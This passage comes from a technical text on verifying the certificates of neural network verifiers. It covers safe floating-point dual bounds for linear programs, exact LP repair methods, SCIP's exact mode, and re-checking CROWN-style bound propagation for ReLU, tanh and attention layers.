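The witness for $a_3 \le \tfrac53$ had eight multipliers. Suppose the verifier exports them with four decimal places, so that $\tfrac{5}{12}$ becomes 0.4167 and $\tfrac{5}{24}$, which occurs twice, becomes 0.2083. The value $\tfrac58 = 0.625$ is unaffected. Multiplying the right-hand sides by these numbers and adding up gives about 1.66663. This is not a valid bound for the relaxation, which allows $a_3$ to reach $\tfrac53 \approx 1.66667$. Three columns no longer cancel:

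| Variable | Residual | Interval | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ | $\tfrac{1}{10000}$ | $[0, 1]$ | $\tfrac{1}{10000}$ |
| $z_1$ | $-\tfrac{1}{30000}$ | $[-1, 2]$ | $\tfrac{1}{30000}$ |
| $z_2$ | $\tfrac{1}{30000}$ | $[-2, 1]$ | $\tfrac{1}{30000}$ |

With these three amounts the bound is exactly 1.6668. This is slightly weaker than $\tfrac53$ but well below $\tfrac74$, so the rounded witness proves the claim. The verifier could also omit the multipliers of the two box rows. The residuals of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would then be 0.625 and 0.2084, and maximizing the residual terms over the box would again give 1.6668.

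A verifier with margin to spare can therefore deliberately round its multipliers to shorten the witness. In *Safe/Verifiable GMI cuts*, Eifler and Gleixner similarly round the coefficients of cuts, the extra inequalities that the solver SCIP derives during its search, because coefficients with long fractions had drastically slowed a few exact computations. They replace each coefficient with a nearby fraction whose denominator is at most $2^{17}$. To compensate, they multiply the difference by the variable's bound and adjust the right-hand side accordingly.

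### Getting the formula right in floating point

A checker can do all of this in fractions. It can also work in floating point, as Neumaier and Shcherbina intended, if it controls the direction of rounding. For a lower bound, the final sum must round down. The checker computes each residual twice, once rounding down and once rounding up, to get an interval $[\underline{r}_i, \overline{r}_i]$ that contains the true value. It needs both ends because a smaller $r_i$ makes $r_i x_i$ larger when $x_i$ is negative. For each variable, it then takes the smallest of the four products of $\underline{r}_i$ and $\overline{r}_i$ with $l_i$ and $u_i$, rounded down, and adds these over all variables.

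Safe bounds are easy to get wrong. Guilbeau, Hossain and colleagues, in *A Review of Computation of Mathematically Rigorous Bounds on Optima*, found sign errors in the 2004 paper. For problems whose constraints have limits on both sides, the printed pseudo-code has $A^{\top}\lambda + c$ where the algebra requires $A^{\top}\lambda - c$, and the text is inconsistent about which of two multiplier vectors to subtract from the other. None of the more than thirty citing publications they list had reported the errors. They noticed them only because their optimisation package, GlobSol, kept reaching contradictory conclusions, and only after ruling out every other cause.

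Their test problem is a small portfolio model with a minimum of about 14,666.67. The printed formulas give a lower bound of $-30,333.34$, which is valid but too low to be useful. When they reversed the sign of the objective, the minimum became $-18,000$, but the printed formulas gave $-3,022.57$, which is above the minimum and so is not a lower bound. The corrected formulas give valid bounds of 14,526.39 for the original problem and $-18,962.81$ for the reversed one, about 1% and 5% below the minima.

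Guilbeau and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic for the whole expression because it leaves fewer chances for sign errors. They also warn that software packages use different sign conventions for dual variables, and that an implementer's correction may use variable bounds that the linear program doesn't contain. With these extra bounds, the safe bound can exceed the program's optimum. This is harmless for a network as long as every true behaviour satisfies the extra bounds, but anyone who tests the checker against the solver's optimum will mistake it for a bug.

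Wang and colleagues restate the method for program analysis, and their printed pseudo-code has a different flaw. It takes the largest of four dot products over all variables, when it should take the largest product for each variable and sum these. For example, with residuals 1 and $-1$ and two variables in $[0, 1]$, the true maximum of $r^{\top}x$ is 1, at $x = (1, 0)$, but all four dot products are 0.

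A wrong sign in the correction lets the checker accept false claims, whereas a sign error in the verifier can at worst lose a proof. Comparing the bound with the objective value at any feasible point catches many of these errors with little computation, because a valid lower bound cannot exceed that value. Here, a single feasible point with value $-18,000$ shows that $-3,022.57$ is not a valid lower bound. For a network checker, the corresponding test is to run the network on sample inputs and look for outputs above the "safe" upper bound.

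### Infeasible programs and rounded constraints

When a solver returns a Farkas vector to show that a system has no solution, the vector is as inexact as its other multipliers, and the same correction repairs it. Cook et al. (2009), in *Numerically Safe Gomory Mixed-Integer Cuts*, credit Neumaier and Shcherbina with these safe infeasibility certificates too. With $c = 0$ the residual is $r = -A^{\top}y$, and the derivation gives

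$$0 \ge y^{\top}b + \sum_i \min(r_i l_i,\; r_i u_i)$$

for every solution $x$. If the right-hand side is positive, no solution exists. In the example, adding the row $-a_3 \le -\tfrac74$ with multiplier 1 to the rounded witness leads to $0 \le 1.6668 - 1.75 = -0.0832$, a contradiction.

Steffy and Wolter compared two ways of discarding an infeasible subproblem during a search. One builds an exact Farkas vector. The other only looks for a dual solution whose bound is worse than the best known solution, and it was 4% faster on average. A network verifier can use its threshold $t$ in place of the best known solution. If the relaxation has no solution, then for any threshold, some multipliers give a bound past it, so the verifier can export an ordinary bound in this case too.

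So far the matrix $A$ has been exact and only $y$ approximate. The weights of a trained network are finite binary numbers, so they can be represented exactly, but the slope $u/(u-l)$ of a triangle's upper edge usually has no finite binary form. One solution is to multiply the inequality by $u - l$, which avoids the division. This turns $a_1 \le \tfrac23(z_1 + 1)$ into $3a_1 - 2z_1 \le 2$ and changes its multiplier from $\tfrac58$ to $\tfrac{5}{24}$.

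Another solution is to let entries of $A$, $b$ and $c$ be intervals and compute the residual as an interval. For example, if the slope and the constant in the upper edge of $a_1$ are both known only to lie between 0.6666 and 0.6667, the residual of $z_1$ lies between $-0.000075$ and $-0.0000125$. The right-hand side can also be slightly larger, and the safe bound rises by less than 0.0001, from 1.6668 to about 1.66687.

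Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents*, use a coarser version. They had AI agents search for relaxations that give better lower bounds on two mathematical constants, and the coefficients of these relaxations include irrational numbers. Let $\varepsilon_A$, $\varepsilon_b$ and $\varepsilon_c$ limit the rounding error in each entry of $A$, $b$ and $c$, let $\rho$ be the largest residual, and let $X$ limit the sum of the absolute values of the variables. In the notation used here, the safe bound is

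$$y^{\top}b - (\rho + \varepsilon_A \lVert y\rVert_1 + \varepsilon_c)\,X - \varepsilon_b \lVert y \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert y \rVert_1$ is the sum of the multipliers' absolute values. With it they raised the proven lower bound on one of the constants from 1.28 to 1.2937. The formula needs only a few numbers, but it charges the worst residual to every variable, whereas the sum over individual variables charges each one its own.

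Many solvers also simplify a problem before solving it. *Computational Experience with Rigorous Error Bounds for the Netlib Linear Programming Library* (Keil and Jansson, 2006) cites earlier work in which rounding errors at this stage turned feasible problems into infeasible ones and vice versa.

### When variables have no finite bounds

Christian Jansson independently derived a similar bound at about the same time, and his version allows infinite variable limits and interval data. If a variable is limited on only one side, $r_i x_i$ still has a finite lower bound as long as the residual $r_i$ has the right sign, which is $r_i \ge 0$ for a variable with only a lower limit. If a variable has no limits, its residual must be exactly zero, and the method proves this by finding an interval of multipliers that is certain to contain an exact solution. If the solver's output fails these conditions,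 the method changes the linear program slightly to push the next approximate solution further inside the allowed region, then solves again. When all variable limits are finite, Jansson's bound is the same as Neumaier and Shcherbina's.

In a later paper, *Guaranteed Accuracy for Conic Programming Problems in Vector Lattices*, Jansson (2018) stresses that this computation can run as a separate step outside the solver, and that the approximate solutions need not satisfy any constraint exactly. Poor approximate solutions give a loose bound. These properties make the method suitable for a checker that receives its multipliers from an untrusted program.

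Keil and Jansson tested the method on 87 problems from NETLIB, a standard collection that includes oil refinery, airline scheduling and aircraft design problems. An earlier study had found 71% of the collection to be ill-conditioned, meaning that tiny changes in the data can change the answer drastically. Keil and Jansson still obtained finite lower bounds for 76 of the 87 problems, using lp_solve with default settings. The relative error was almost always at most about $10^{-8}$, which is roughly the best one can expect from a solver that stops at $10^{-9}$. Sixty-five problems needed one extra round of solving.

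Only three of the problems had finite bounds on every variable, as a network relaxation does, and these three needed no extra solving. Computing the safe bound took at most 0.3% of the original solution time for two of them and 48% for the third. The interval library stored every matrix in full, including the zeros, which inflated some of these times. When Keil and Jansson let every number in the problems vary by one part in a million, 74 problems still had finite lower bounds.

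How tight the bound is depends heavily on the quality of the solver. With an older version of lp_solve, the lower bound was $-737$ for a problem whose optimum is $-70$, and below $-10^{13}$ for another whose optimum is about $-52$. Those bounds are correct but too loose to be useful.

Steffy and Wolter propose a different repair, which they call project-and-shift. It treats all constraints as rows, so that an exact dual solution must satisfy $A^{\top}y = c$ and $y \ge 0$. The projection solves $A^{\top}w = r$ in exact arithmetic and adds $w$ to $y$. Now every column cancels, but some multipliers may be slightly negative. The shift mixes the result with a dual solution $y^*$, computed exactly in advance, whose relevant entries are all positive:

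$$(1 - \lambda)(y + w) + \lambda y^*.$$

Any such mixture still satisfies the equation, and the method uses the smallest $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 that leaves no negative entry. Finding $y^*$ requires solving one or two linear programs exactly, and the projection requires an exact factorisation of part of $A$. Both $y^*$ and the factorisation can be reused for every subproblem of a search.

They compared the methods on 59 integer programs. These are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers, and solvers handle each one by splitting it into many linear programs. Only 28 had finite bounds on all variables, but project-and-shift could be applied to 57. On 49 problems that all methods solved within 24 hours, the average solving time was 453 seconds with the fastest version of project-and-shift and 846 seconds when every linear program was solved exactly. For a single linear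 program, project-and-shift is slower, because its preparation alone took 2.7 seconds on average, while solving the program exactly took 1.3 seconds.

On 24 problems with finite bounds throughout, the search took an average of 77.0 seconds with the bound shift, 385.0 with project-and-shift and 510.4 with exact solutions. An ordinary floating-point search without any guarantee took 58.4 seconds, so the bound shift added about a third to the total search time. This comparison is the most relevant one for network verifiers because their variables always have finite bounds.

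### Recovering an exact dual solution

Sometimes the safe bound falls just short of the threshold, and the loss from rounding is the reason. One can then try to guess the exact multipliers. Rational reconstruction looks for a fraction with a small denominator near each floating-point number, using continued fractions. For 0.4167 the expansion begins

$$0.4167 = \cfrac{1}{2 + \cfrac{1}{2 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cfrac{1}{1 + \cfrac{1}{207 + \cdots}}}}}$$

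and cutting it off after each step gives $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac25$, $\tfrac37$, $\tfrac{5}{12}$ and $\tfrac{1038}{2491}$. The jump in the denominator from 12 to 2491 suggests that $\tfrac{5}{12}$ is the intended number. The same procedure turns 0.2083 into $\tfrac{5}{24}$. With these values the exact check succeeds and the bound is $\tfrac53$ again. The guess needs no justification, because the exact check would reject a wrong one.

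Rational reconstruction works only when the exact multipliers have small denominators. A double-precision number near 1 has 53 bits, enough to identify a fraction only up to a denominator of about $2^{26}$. The best multipliers for a real network solve a system of hundreds or thousands of equations with trained weights as coefficients, so the multipliers' denominators can have thousands of digits. The method is therefore unlikely to help much beyond small or heavily rounded networks.

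Exact linear programming solvers avoid the guess. The optimum lies at a corner of the allowed region, where certain constraints hold with equality, and a floating-point solver usually identifies the right constraints even when its numbers are slightly off. An exact solver takes this list of constraints, called a basis, solves the resulting equations in fractions and checks whether the solution is optimal. Keil's *A Comparison of Software Packages for Verified Linear Programming* explains that if the solution isn't optimal, the solver QSopt_ex repeats the floating-point computation with more digits until the basis proves optimal. The solver SoPlex uses iterative refinement. It computes the remaining errors of an approximate solution exactly, scales them up to form a new linear program of the same shape, solves that program in ordinary floating point to obtain a correction, and repeats. Both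 methods give the tightest bound that the relaxation permits.

A network's layered structure also allows an exact repair that takes much less computation. The checker works from the output back to the inputs, as in backward substitution, and changes one multiplier per column to make that column's residual zero. For a pre-activation, it changes the multiplier of its layer equation. For a ReLU's output $a$, it changes the multiplier of either the upper edge or $-a \le 0$, depending on the residual's sign. Each change affects only columns that the checker has yet to reach. After the pass, only the inputs have residuals, and these are included in the maximum over the box. In the example, the pass turns 0.4167 back into $\tfrac{5}{12}$ and gives $\tfrac53$. This repair amounts to Steffy and Wolter's projection without the factorisation or the extra dual solution.

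### How often the cheap correction is enough

In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) checked a floating-point solver's decisions after the fact. They ran SCIP on 57 numerically easy integer programs and 50 that other researchers had selected as numerically difficult, with a limit of three hours for each. SCIP splits a problem into cases and closes each final case, or leaf, because its linear program is infeasible, its bound shows that it can't improve on the best known solution, or it contains a solution. For every leaf, Hoen and Gleixner tried methods in order of increasing computation, starting with floating-point checks including the safe bound, then rational reconstruction, then an exact solution from SCIP's basis, and finally exact solving from scratch.

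| Problems | Leaves | Floating point | Reconstruction | Exact basis | Exact solving | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19,952,937 | 93.76% | 2.93% | 0.46% | 2.85% | 0.0002% |
| Easy, some variables unbounded | 424,881 | 65.18% | 0.15% | 4.78% | 29.89% | 0.0002% |
| Difficult | 8,389,838 | 99.69% | 0.0% | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.0054% |
| Difficult, some variables unbounded | 71,221 | 94.89% | 0.02% | 1.22% | 3.86% | 0.0014% |

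The floating-point methods settled nearly all leaves but did much worse where variables lacked finite bounds, as expected from the derivation. The percentages are calculated over leaves, so a few problems with hundreds of thousands of leaves dominate them. This may be why the methods appear to do better on the difficult set than on the easy one.

Wrong decisions were rare, but a single one can reverse the answer. SCIP reported that one of the difficult problems had no solution, although it has one with value 200. SCIP had closed 7,414 leaves and was wrong about only one of them. In network verification, this result would be a false "unsat". On another problem, SCIP returned 11,209 as the optimum when the true value is about 113,091. The original run made at least one wrong decision on half of the difficult problems. Good average accuracy therefore doesn't remove the need to check every leaf,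 and most leaves take little computation to check.

SCIP 10, a production solver released in November 2025, uses these methods in a mode that solves integer programs with no numerical error. According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025), this mode computes most bounds with bound shift or project-and-shift and calls an exact solver when these fail, for example because a variable is unbounded. It also calls the exact solver in some situations where a tighter bound is likely to save work, such as when the floating-point bound is near the value needed to close a case.

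The exact mode also uses dual multipliers to narrow the ranges of variables. When SCIP closes a case, the multipliers that justify this combine the original constraints into a single new inequality, $(y^{\top}A)x \ge y^{\top}b$, which SCIP can use in all other cases because it holds there too. The exact mode computes this inequality in floating point with controlled rounding, so that the stored version remains valid. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* (Borst, Eifler and Gleixner, 2024) introduces this safe dual proof analysis, along with a safe way to narrow the ranges, and reports a 23% performance improvement on MIPLIB 2017, a standard benchmark for integer programming.

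Hojny and colleagues compared the exact mode with two floating-point versions of SCIP on the same benchmark, using three random seeds per problem and a two-hour limit. With each seed counted as a separate instance, the exact mode solved 161, a floating-point version restricted to the same features solved 235, and the default version solved 342. On the instances that all three solved, the exact mode took 3.6 times as long as the restricted version and 6.8 times as long as the default. Much of the difference has little to do with safe bounds. The exact mode examined more than twice as many cases as the restricted version, partly because exactly feasible solutions are harder to find and partly because it must close the gap between its bounds completely.

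SCIP can also write its derivation to a file in the VIPR format, which records each linear programming bound as a list of constraints and their multipliers. A small separate program checks the file, and another checker has been formally proved correct. According to Hojny and colleagues, writing and checking the file together take no longer than solving the problem.

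## Re-checking linear bounds of the CROWN kind

A checker can recompute a CROWN-style verifier's bound in one backward pass through the network if it is given the lines the verifier used. We assume for now that the intermediate bounds $[l, u]$ of all hidden neurons are correct.

### Backward substitution in formulas

Let $a^0 = x$ be the input, and let layer $k$ compute $z^k = W^k a^{k-1} + b^k$ and $a^k = \sigma(z^k)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. The verifier wants a lower bound on $c^{\top}a^n$. (For an upper bound, it bounds $-c^{\top}a^n$ from below and changes the sign.) It has two lines for every neuron,

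$$p_i z + q_i \;\le\; \sigma(z) \;\le\; P_i z + Q_i \qquad \text{for } l_i \le z \le u_i.$$

Throughout the pass, the verifier maintains an inequality of the form

$$c^{\top}a^n \ge g^{\top}a^k + d,$$

which at the start is the trivial one with $k = n$, $g = c$ and $d = 0$. Moving back one layer takes two steps. The first replaces each $a_i$ with a line. A positive coefficient $g_i$ needs the lower line, because the whole expression must not increase. A negative one needs the upper line, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the inequality. The coefficient of $z_i$ is therefore

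$$h_i = \begin{cases} g_i\,p_i & \text{if } g_i \ge 0,\\ g_i\,P_i & \text{if } g_i < 0,\end{cases}$$

and $d$ grows by $g_i q_i$ or $g_i Q_i$ accordingly. The second step goes through the weights. It replaces $g$ with $(W^k)^{\top}h$ and adds $h^{\top}b^k$ to $d$, which is exact. When only the inputs remain, the smallest value over the box is

$$d + \sum_{g_i > 0} g_i l_i + \sum_{g_i < 0} g_i u_i,$$

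where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are now the limits of the inputs. For other input sets, only this last formula changes. If the inputs may move by a Euclidean distance of at most $\varepsilon$ from a point $x_0$, for example, the minimum is $d + g^{\top}x_0 - \varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_2$, and the checker has to round the square root in the norm upwards.

The verifier can also stop the pass early, at any layer, by replacing the remaining neurons with the ends of their intervals. According to *Bound Propagation Approaches in Neural Network Verification*, DeepPoly does this at every layer it passes, whereas CROWN does it only at the inputs. Neither choice is always better. In the example network, the lower bound on $a_1$ alone is 0 if the pass stops immediately, but $-1$ if it continues to the inputs with the lower line $z_1$. For the upper bound on $a_3$, stopping at $a_1$ and $a_2$ gives $\tfrac58(2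 + 1) = \tfrac{15}{8}$, which is too weak to prove $a_3 < \tfrac74$, whereas continuing gives $\tfrac53$.

Many networks have branches, such as skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. The pass must sum the coefficients from all of a node's consumers before it substitutes for that node. For example, let $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - z_1$ with $z_1 \in [-1, 2]$. The upper line gives $y \le \tfrac23(z_1 + 1) - z_1 = \tfrac23 - \tfrac13 z_1 \le 1$, which is the true maximum. Bounding the two branches separately gives only $y \le 2 + 1 = 3$.

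Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe an algorithm that counts each node's unprocessed consumers and keeps a single running constant for the whole graph. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, use similar counters. A checker can replace the counters with a fixed reverse topological order. LeCates and Wu argue that such an order would not be enough, but by definition it lists every node after all its consumers.

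### Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid

To bound $a_1 - a_2$ from below in the example, the pass uses the lower line $\alpha z_1$ for $a_1$ and the upper line $\tfrac13(z_2 + 2)$ for $a_2$:

$$a_1 - a_2 \;\ge\; \alpha z_1 - \tfrac13 z_2 - \tfrac23 \;=\; \left(\alpha - \tfrac13\right)x_1 + \left(\alpha + \tfrac13\right)x_2 - \tfrac23.$$

Over the box, the term in $x_1$ has minimum $-|\alpha - \tfrac13|$ and the term in $x_2$ has minimum 0, so the lower bound is $-\tfrac23 - |\alpha - \tfrac13|$.

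| Slope $\alpha$ | Lower bound on $a_1 - a_2$ |
|---|---|
| $1/3$ | $-2/3$ |
| $0.3333$ | $-0.6667$ |
| $85/256$ | about $-0.6680$ |
| $0$ | $-1$ |
| $1$ | $-4/3$ |

The true minimum is 0, because $x_2 \ge 0$ makes $z_1$ at least as large as $z_2$. All five bounds are valid. A verifier can therefore round its slopes in any way, even to one byte each as in the third row, and this can only loosen the bound.

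The original CROWN method sets each slope to $\alpha = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. Here $z_1 \in [-1, 2]$, so the rule gives $\alpha = 1$ and the bound $-\tfrac43$, which is worse than the $-1$ that plain intervals give. The best slope depends on the rest of the network. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) points out that every slope between 0 and 1 gives a tightest possible lower line, and that tighter lines can still lead to a looser final bound.

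α-CROWN searches for relaxation slopes by taking gradient steps that improve the final bound. LeCates and Wu's Luna, a C++ implementation, starts this search from the slopes ordinary CROWN would use. It optimises one set of slopes for lower bounds and another for upper bounds, since the best values can differ. A witness should therefore record which set belongs to which bound, but if the verifier mixes them up, the checker still computes a valid bound. The check also doesn't depend on whether the search converged.

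### Testing a line against the ReLU

Some verifiers export complete lines, with a slope and an intercept. The checker must then test each line, but it needs to look at only two or three points. A line $Pz + Q$ lies above the ReLU on $[l, u]$ exactly when it does so at the two ends:

$$Pl + Q \ge \max(0, l), \qquad Pu + Q \ge \max(0, u).$$

This is enough because the ReLU is convex and so never rises above the straight line between two of its points. For a line $pz + q$ below the ReLU, the checker must also look at the bend. The difference between the ReLU and the line consists of two straight pieces that meet at 0, so its smallest value is at $l$, 0 or $u$. For $l < 0 < u$ the conditions are

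$$pl + q \le 0, \qquad q \le 0, \qquad pu + q \le u.$$

For a line through the origin, $q = 0$ and the conditions reduce to $0 \le p \le 1$. This range doesn't depend on $l$ or $u$, so a mistake in the intermediate bounds cannot invalidate a lower line $\alpha z$, although upper lines do depend on those bounds.

Rounding can also make an upper line invalid. The exact upper line for $a_1$ on $[-1, 2]$ is $\tfrac23 z + \tfrac23$. Rounded to four places, it might become $0.6666z + 0.6666$, which equals 1.9998 at $z = 2$, where the ReLU is 2. A checker that skipped the test would accept this line as a proof that $a_1 < 1.9999$, which is false at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Raising the intercept to 0.6668 fixes the line, which then equals exactly 2 at $z = 2$ and 0.0002 at $z = -1$.

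The repair works for any slope. The smallest valid intercept for an upper line with slope $P$ on $[l, u]$, with $l < 0 < u$, is

$$Q = \max\bigl(-Pl,\; (1 - P)u\bigr).$$

For $P = 0.6666$ the two candidates are 0.6666 and 0.6668. A well-designed format therefore lets the verifier export only the slope and has the checker compute the intercept, so the slope of the upper line can be chosen as freely as $\alpha$. Alternatively, the verifier can write the line as $P(z - l)$, which passes through $(l, 0)$, and round $P$ up. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* allows every slope of at least $u/(u - l)$ in this form.

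These tests also avoid a possible division by zero. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) includes a short specification of DeepPoly that treats a neuron as active if $l > 0$, as inactive if $u < 0$, and otherwise computes the slope $u/(u - l)$. A neuron with $l = u = 0$ falls into the last case, where the denominator is 0. A checker can give such a neuron the value 0, or test any exported line at the single point 0.

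### Two kinds of witness

The more compact design is a replay, in which the verifier exports the intermediate bounds and the slopes of the lower lines, and the checker performs the whole backward pass itself. The checker needs a slope only for unstable neurons where the pass uses the lower line. Checking the claim $a_3 < \tfrac74$ requires no exported slopes, because that pass uses only upper lines, which the checker can compute from the intervals.

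In the other design, the verifier exports its coefficients at every layer, and the checker tests one layer at a time. Suppose the checker knows the coefficient $g$ of a neuron's output $a$ and reads an exported coefficient $h$ for its pre-activation $z$. It then computes the largest constant $e$ for which

$$g\,\sigma(z) \ge h z + e \qquad \text{for } l \le z \le u.$$

For an unstable ReLU, $e$ is the smallest of the values of $g\max(0, z) - hz$ at $z = l$, $0$ and $u$. The checker adds $e$ to the running constant and continues with $h$, without needing the lines the verifier used.

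For an upper bound, the inequality reverses and the checker takes the largest of the three values. When the coefficients for $a_3$ are rounded to four places and $z_3 \in [-1, \tfrac53]$ is given, the checker gets the following constants.

| Neuron | Coefficient of $a$ | Exported coefficient of $z$ | Values at $l$, 0, $u$ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_3$ | 1 | 0.625 | 0.625, 0, 0.625 | 0.625 |
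| $a_1$ | 0.625 | 0.4167 | 0.4167, 0, 0.4166 | 0.4167 |
| $a_2$ | 0.625 | 0.2083 | 0.4166, 0, 0.4167 | 0.4167 |

The equation $z_3 = a_1 + a_2 - 1$ contributes $-0.625$. The remaining pre-activations sum to $0.625x_1 + 0.2084x_2$, which is at most 0.8334. The total is 1.6668, the same safe bound as the rounded dual solution gave. The bounds match because the exported coefficients are the multipliers that Dvijotham and colleagues attach to the network's equations.

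No exported coefficient can make this check unsound. If a bug changed 0.4167 to $-0.4167$, the constant for $a_1$ would rise to 2.0834 and the final bound to 2.7085. That bound would still be true but too loose to prove the claim, so the checker would reject the witness. An exported coefficient of 0 replaces the neuron with a constant, which stops the pass there. For $z_3 \in [-1, 1]$, this gives the bound $a_3 \le 1$, which substitution through to the inputs misses.

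The verifier may also export rounded coefficients for the outputs $a_i$, which will differ slightly from the product $(W^k)^{\top}h$ that the checker computes. Let $r$ be the checker's vector minus the exported one, and let $l_i$ and $u_i$ now be the bounds on $a_i$. For a lower bound, the checker adds $\sum_i \min(r_i l_i, r_i u_i)$ to the constant and continues with the exported vector. This is the correction used for residuals in linear programming, applied one layer at a time.

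Comparing the two vectors entry by entry would be a mistake. Suppose the checker's own lower bound is $x_1$ on $[-1, 1]$ and the exported one is $0.9x_1$. The exported coefficient is smaller, which looks cautious, but at $x_1 = -1$ the exported bound is $-0.9$, above the $-1$ that the checker can justify. One-sided comparison works for the ends of intervals but not for coefficients. (*TorchLean* rounds both sets of coefficients to a common grid and requires them to match.)

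A replay needs less data than exported coefficients, and its result depends only on the checker's own arithmetic. Exporting the coefficients takes one number per neuron for each bound, but every layer then starts from short, rounded numbers, whereas the fractions in an exact replay grow longer with each layer as they are multiplied by more weights and slopes. Exported coefficients also let the checker test all layers in parallel, and if the final bound is too weak, the checker can use the constants to find which layer loosened it. Both designs multiply by every weight matrix once, so a single pass takes about the same computation in either.

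### Smooth activation functions

For functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, checking a line at two or three points is no longer enough, because the curve can cross the line between them, so the checker has to use the curve's shape. Tanh is convex for negative $z$ and concave for positive $z$. If the whole interval is positive, the tangent at any point lies above the curve and the chord between the ends lies below it. On a negative interval, the tangent lies below the curve and the chord lies above it.

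The difficult case is $l < 0 < u$. For the upper line, CROWN uses binary search to find a tangent to tanh at some $d \ge 0$ that passes through the curve's left end. The checker doesn't have to repeat the search. A tangent at $d \ge 0$ lies on or above tanh for all $z \ge 0$, because tanh is concave there. On $[l, 0]$ tanh is convex, so the gap between the line and the curve is smallest at one of the ends. The concave case already covers $0$, so the checker only has to test that the line is not below tanh at $l$.

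On $[-1, 2]$, for example, the tangent at $d = 0.45$ is $-0.7700$ at $z = -1$, which is below $\tanh(-1) \approx -0.7616$, so it fails as an upper bound. The tangent at $d = 0.5$ is $-0.7176$ there and passes. Every $d$ above about 0.46 passes, so a verifier can round its tangent point up and the bound will still hold. Within the valid range, the verifier can choose the tangent point freely, as it can $\alpha$. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) optimises tangent points in this way for the sine. Because the sine's curvature changes sign repeatedly, a checker has to test a line separately on each convex or concave piece.

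The slope and intercept of a tangent to tanh are usually irrational, so an exported line generally only approximates the tangent. Suppose the verifier exports $0.7864z + 0.07$ for the interval above. The tangent at 0.5 is about $0.78645z + 0.06889$. The exported line is about 0.0011 higher at $z = 0$, and because its slope is slightly smaller, this gap shrinks by about 0.0001 by $z = 2$. The exported line therefore stays above the tangent, and so above tanh, on $[0, 2]$. At $z = -1$ its value is $-0.7164$, which passes the last test.

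This argument requires an enclosure of $\tanh(0.5)$, a pair of numbers guaranteed to have the true value between them. The checker can compute one from the exponential series, since $\tanh(\tfrac12) = (e - 1)/(e + 1)$. The first eight terms of the series for $e$ add up to $\tfrac{685}{252}$, and the remaining terms add up to less than $\tfrac{1}{35280}$. Using exact fraction arithmetic, the checker can then establish that $\tanh(0.5)$ lies between 0.46211 and 0.46212.

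An ordinary library call gives no such guarantee. The floating-point standard IEEE 754 specifies addition, multiplication and square roots exactly, but leaves functions such as exp and tanh mostly to the system's math library. Two machines that conform to the standard can therefore return different results for these functions. TorchLean can take enclosures from Arb, a library for arithmetic with guaranteed error bounds. Arb runs outside the proof assistant, so its results become part of the trusted base. For a few functions, a short series with a proved bound on the remainder would avoid the need to trust Arb.

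A simpler rule avoids tangents altogether. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, contrasts CROWN's tangents with the lines of an earlier verifier, DeepZ. DeepZ uses two parallel lines with a slope $\lambda$ that is nowhere greater than the slope of the curve:

$$\sigma(l) + \lambda(z - l) \;\le\; \sigma(z) \;\le\; \sigma(u) - \lambda(u - z).$$

The slope of tanh or the sigmoid has a single peak, at 0, so its smallest value on an interval is at one of the ends. The verifier can round $\lambda$ down freely, and the checker needs only enclosures at $l$ and $u$. However, the bounds are much looser. For tanh on $[-1, 2]$, $\lambda$ is about 0.07, and at $z = -1$ the upper line is at 0.75 while the curve is at $-0.76$.

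### Products and attention

Transformers multiply quantities that both depend on the input. A linear bound on a product $xy$ is a plane $\alpha x + \beta y + \gamma$. If $x$ and $y$ each lie in an interval, the checker can test the bound exactly by checking the four corners of the rectangle they form. The difference $xy - \alpha x - \beta y - \gamma$ is linear in each variable when the other is fixed, so its smallest and largest values over the rectangle are at the corners.

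The usual planes are the McCormick envelopes. Since $(x - l_x)(y - l_y)$ and $(u_x - x)(u_y - y)$ are never negative,

$$xy \ge l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y, \qquad xy \ge u_y x + u_x y - u_x u_y,$$

and two similar inequalities bound the product from above. For the product $x_1x_2$ of the example's inputs, the two lower planes are $-x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2 - 1$. As Li and colleagues note, any mixture of the two is also valid, so the mixing weight is another free number between 0 and 1. If the verifier exports rounded values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the checker can set $\gamma$ to the smallest value of $xy - \alpha x - \beta y$ at the four corners. Everything stays in fractions.

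*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses such planes for self-attention, the part of a transformer in which every position in a text uses information from all the others. Each position has three vectors, a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies queries with keys to get scores, applies the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and averages the values using those weights. A score is a sum of products, so the verifier can bound each product and add the bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) also does this.

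The softmax weight of position $i$ is $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The exponential function is convex, so any tangent lies below it and the chord lies above it, and the checker needs enclosures of exp to confirm these bounds. For the division $x/y$ with $y > 0$, Shi and colleagues first bound $1/y$ and then the product of $x$ and $1/y$. The reciprocal is also convex for positive $y$, and its tangent at $d > 0$ is $2/d - y/d^2$. If the verifier chooses a fraction for $d$, the test of this tangent is also exact.

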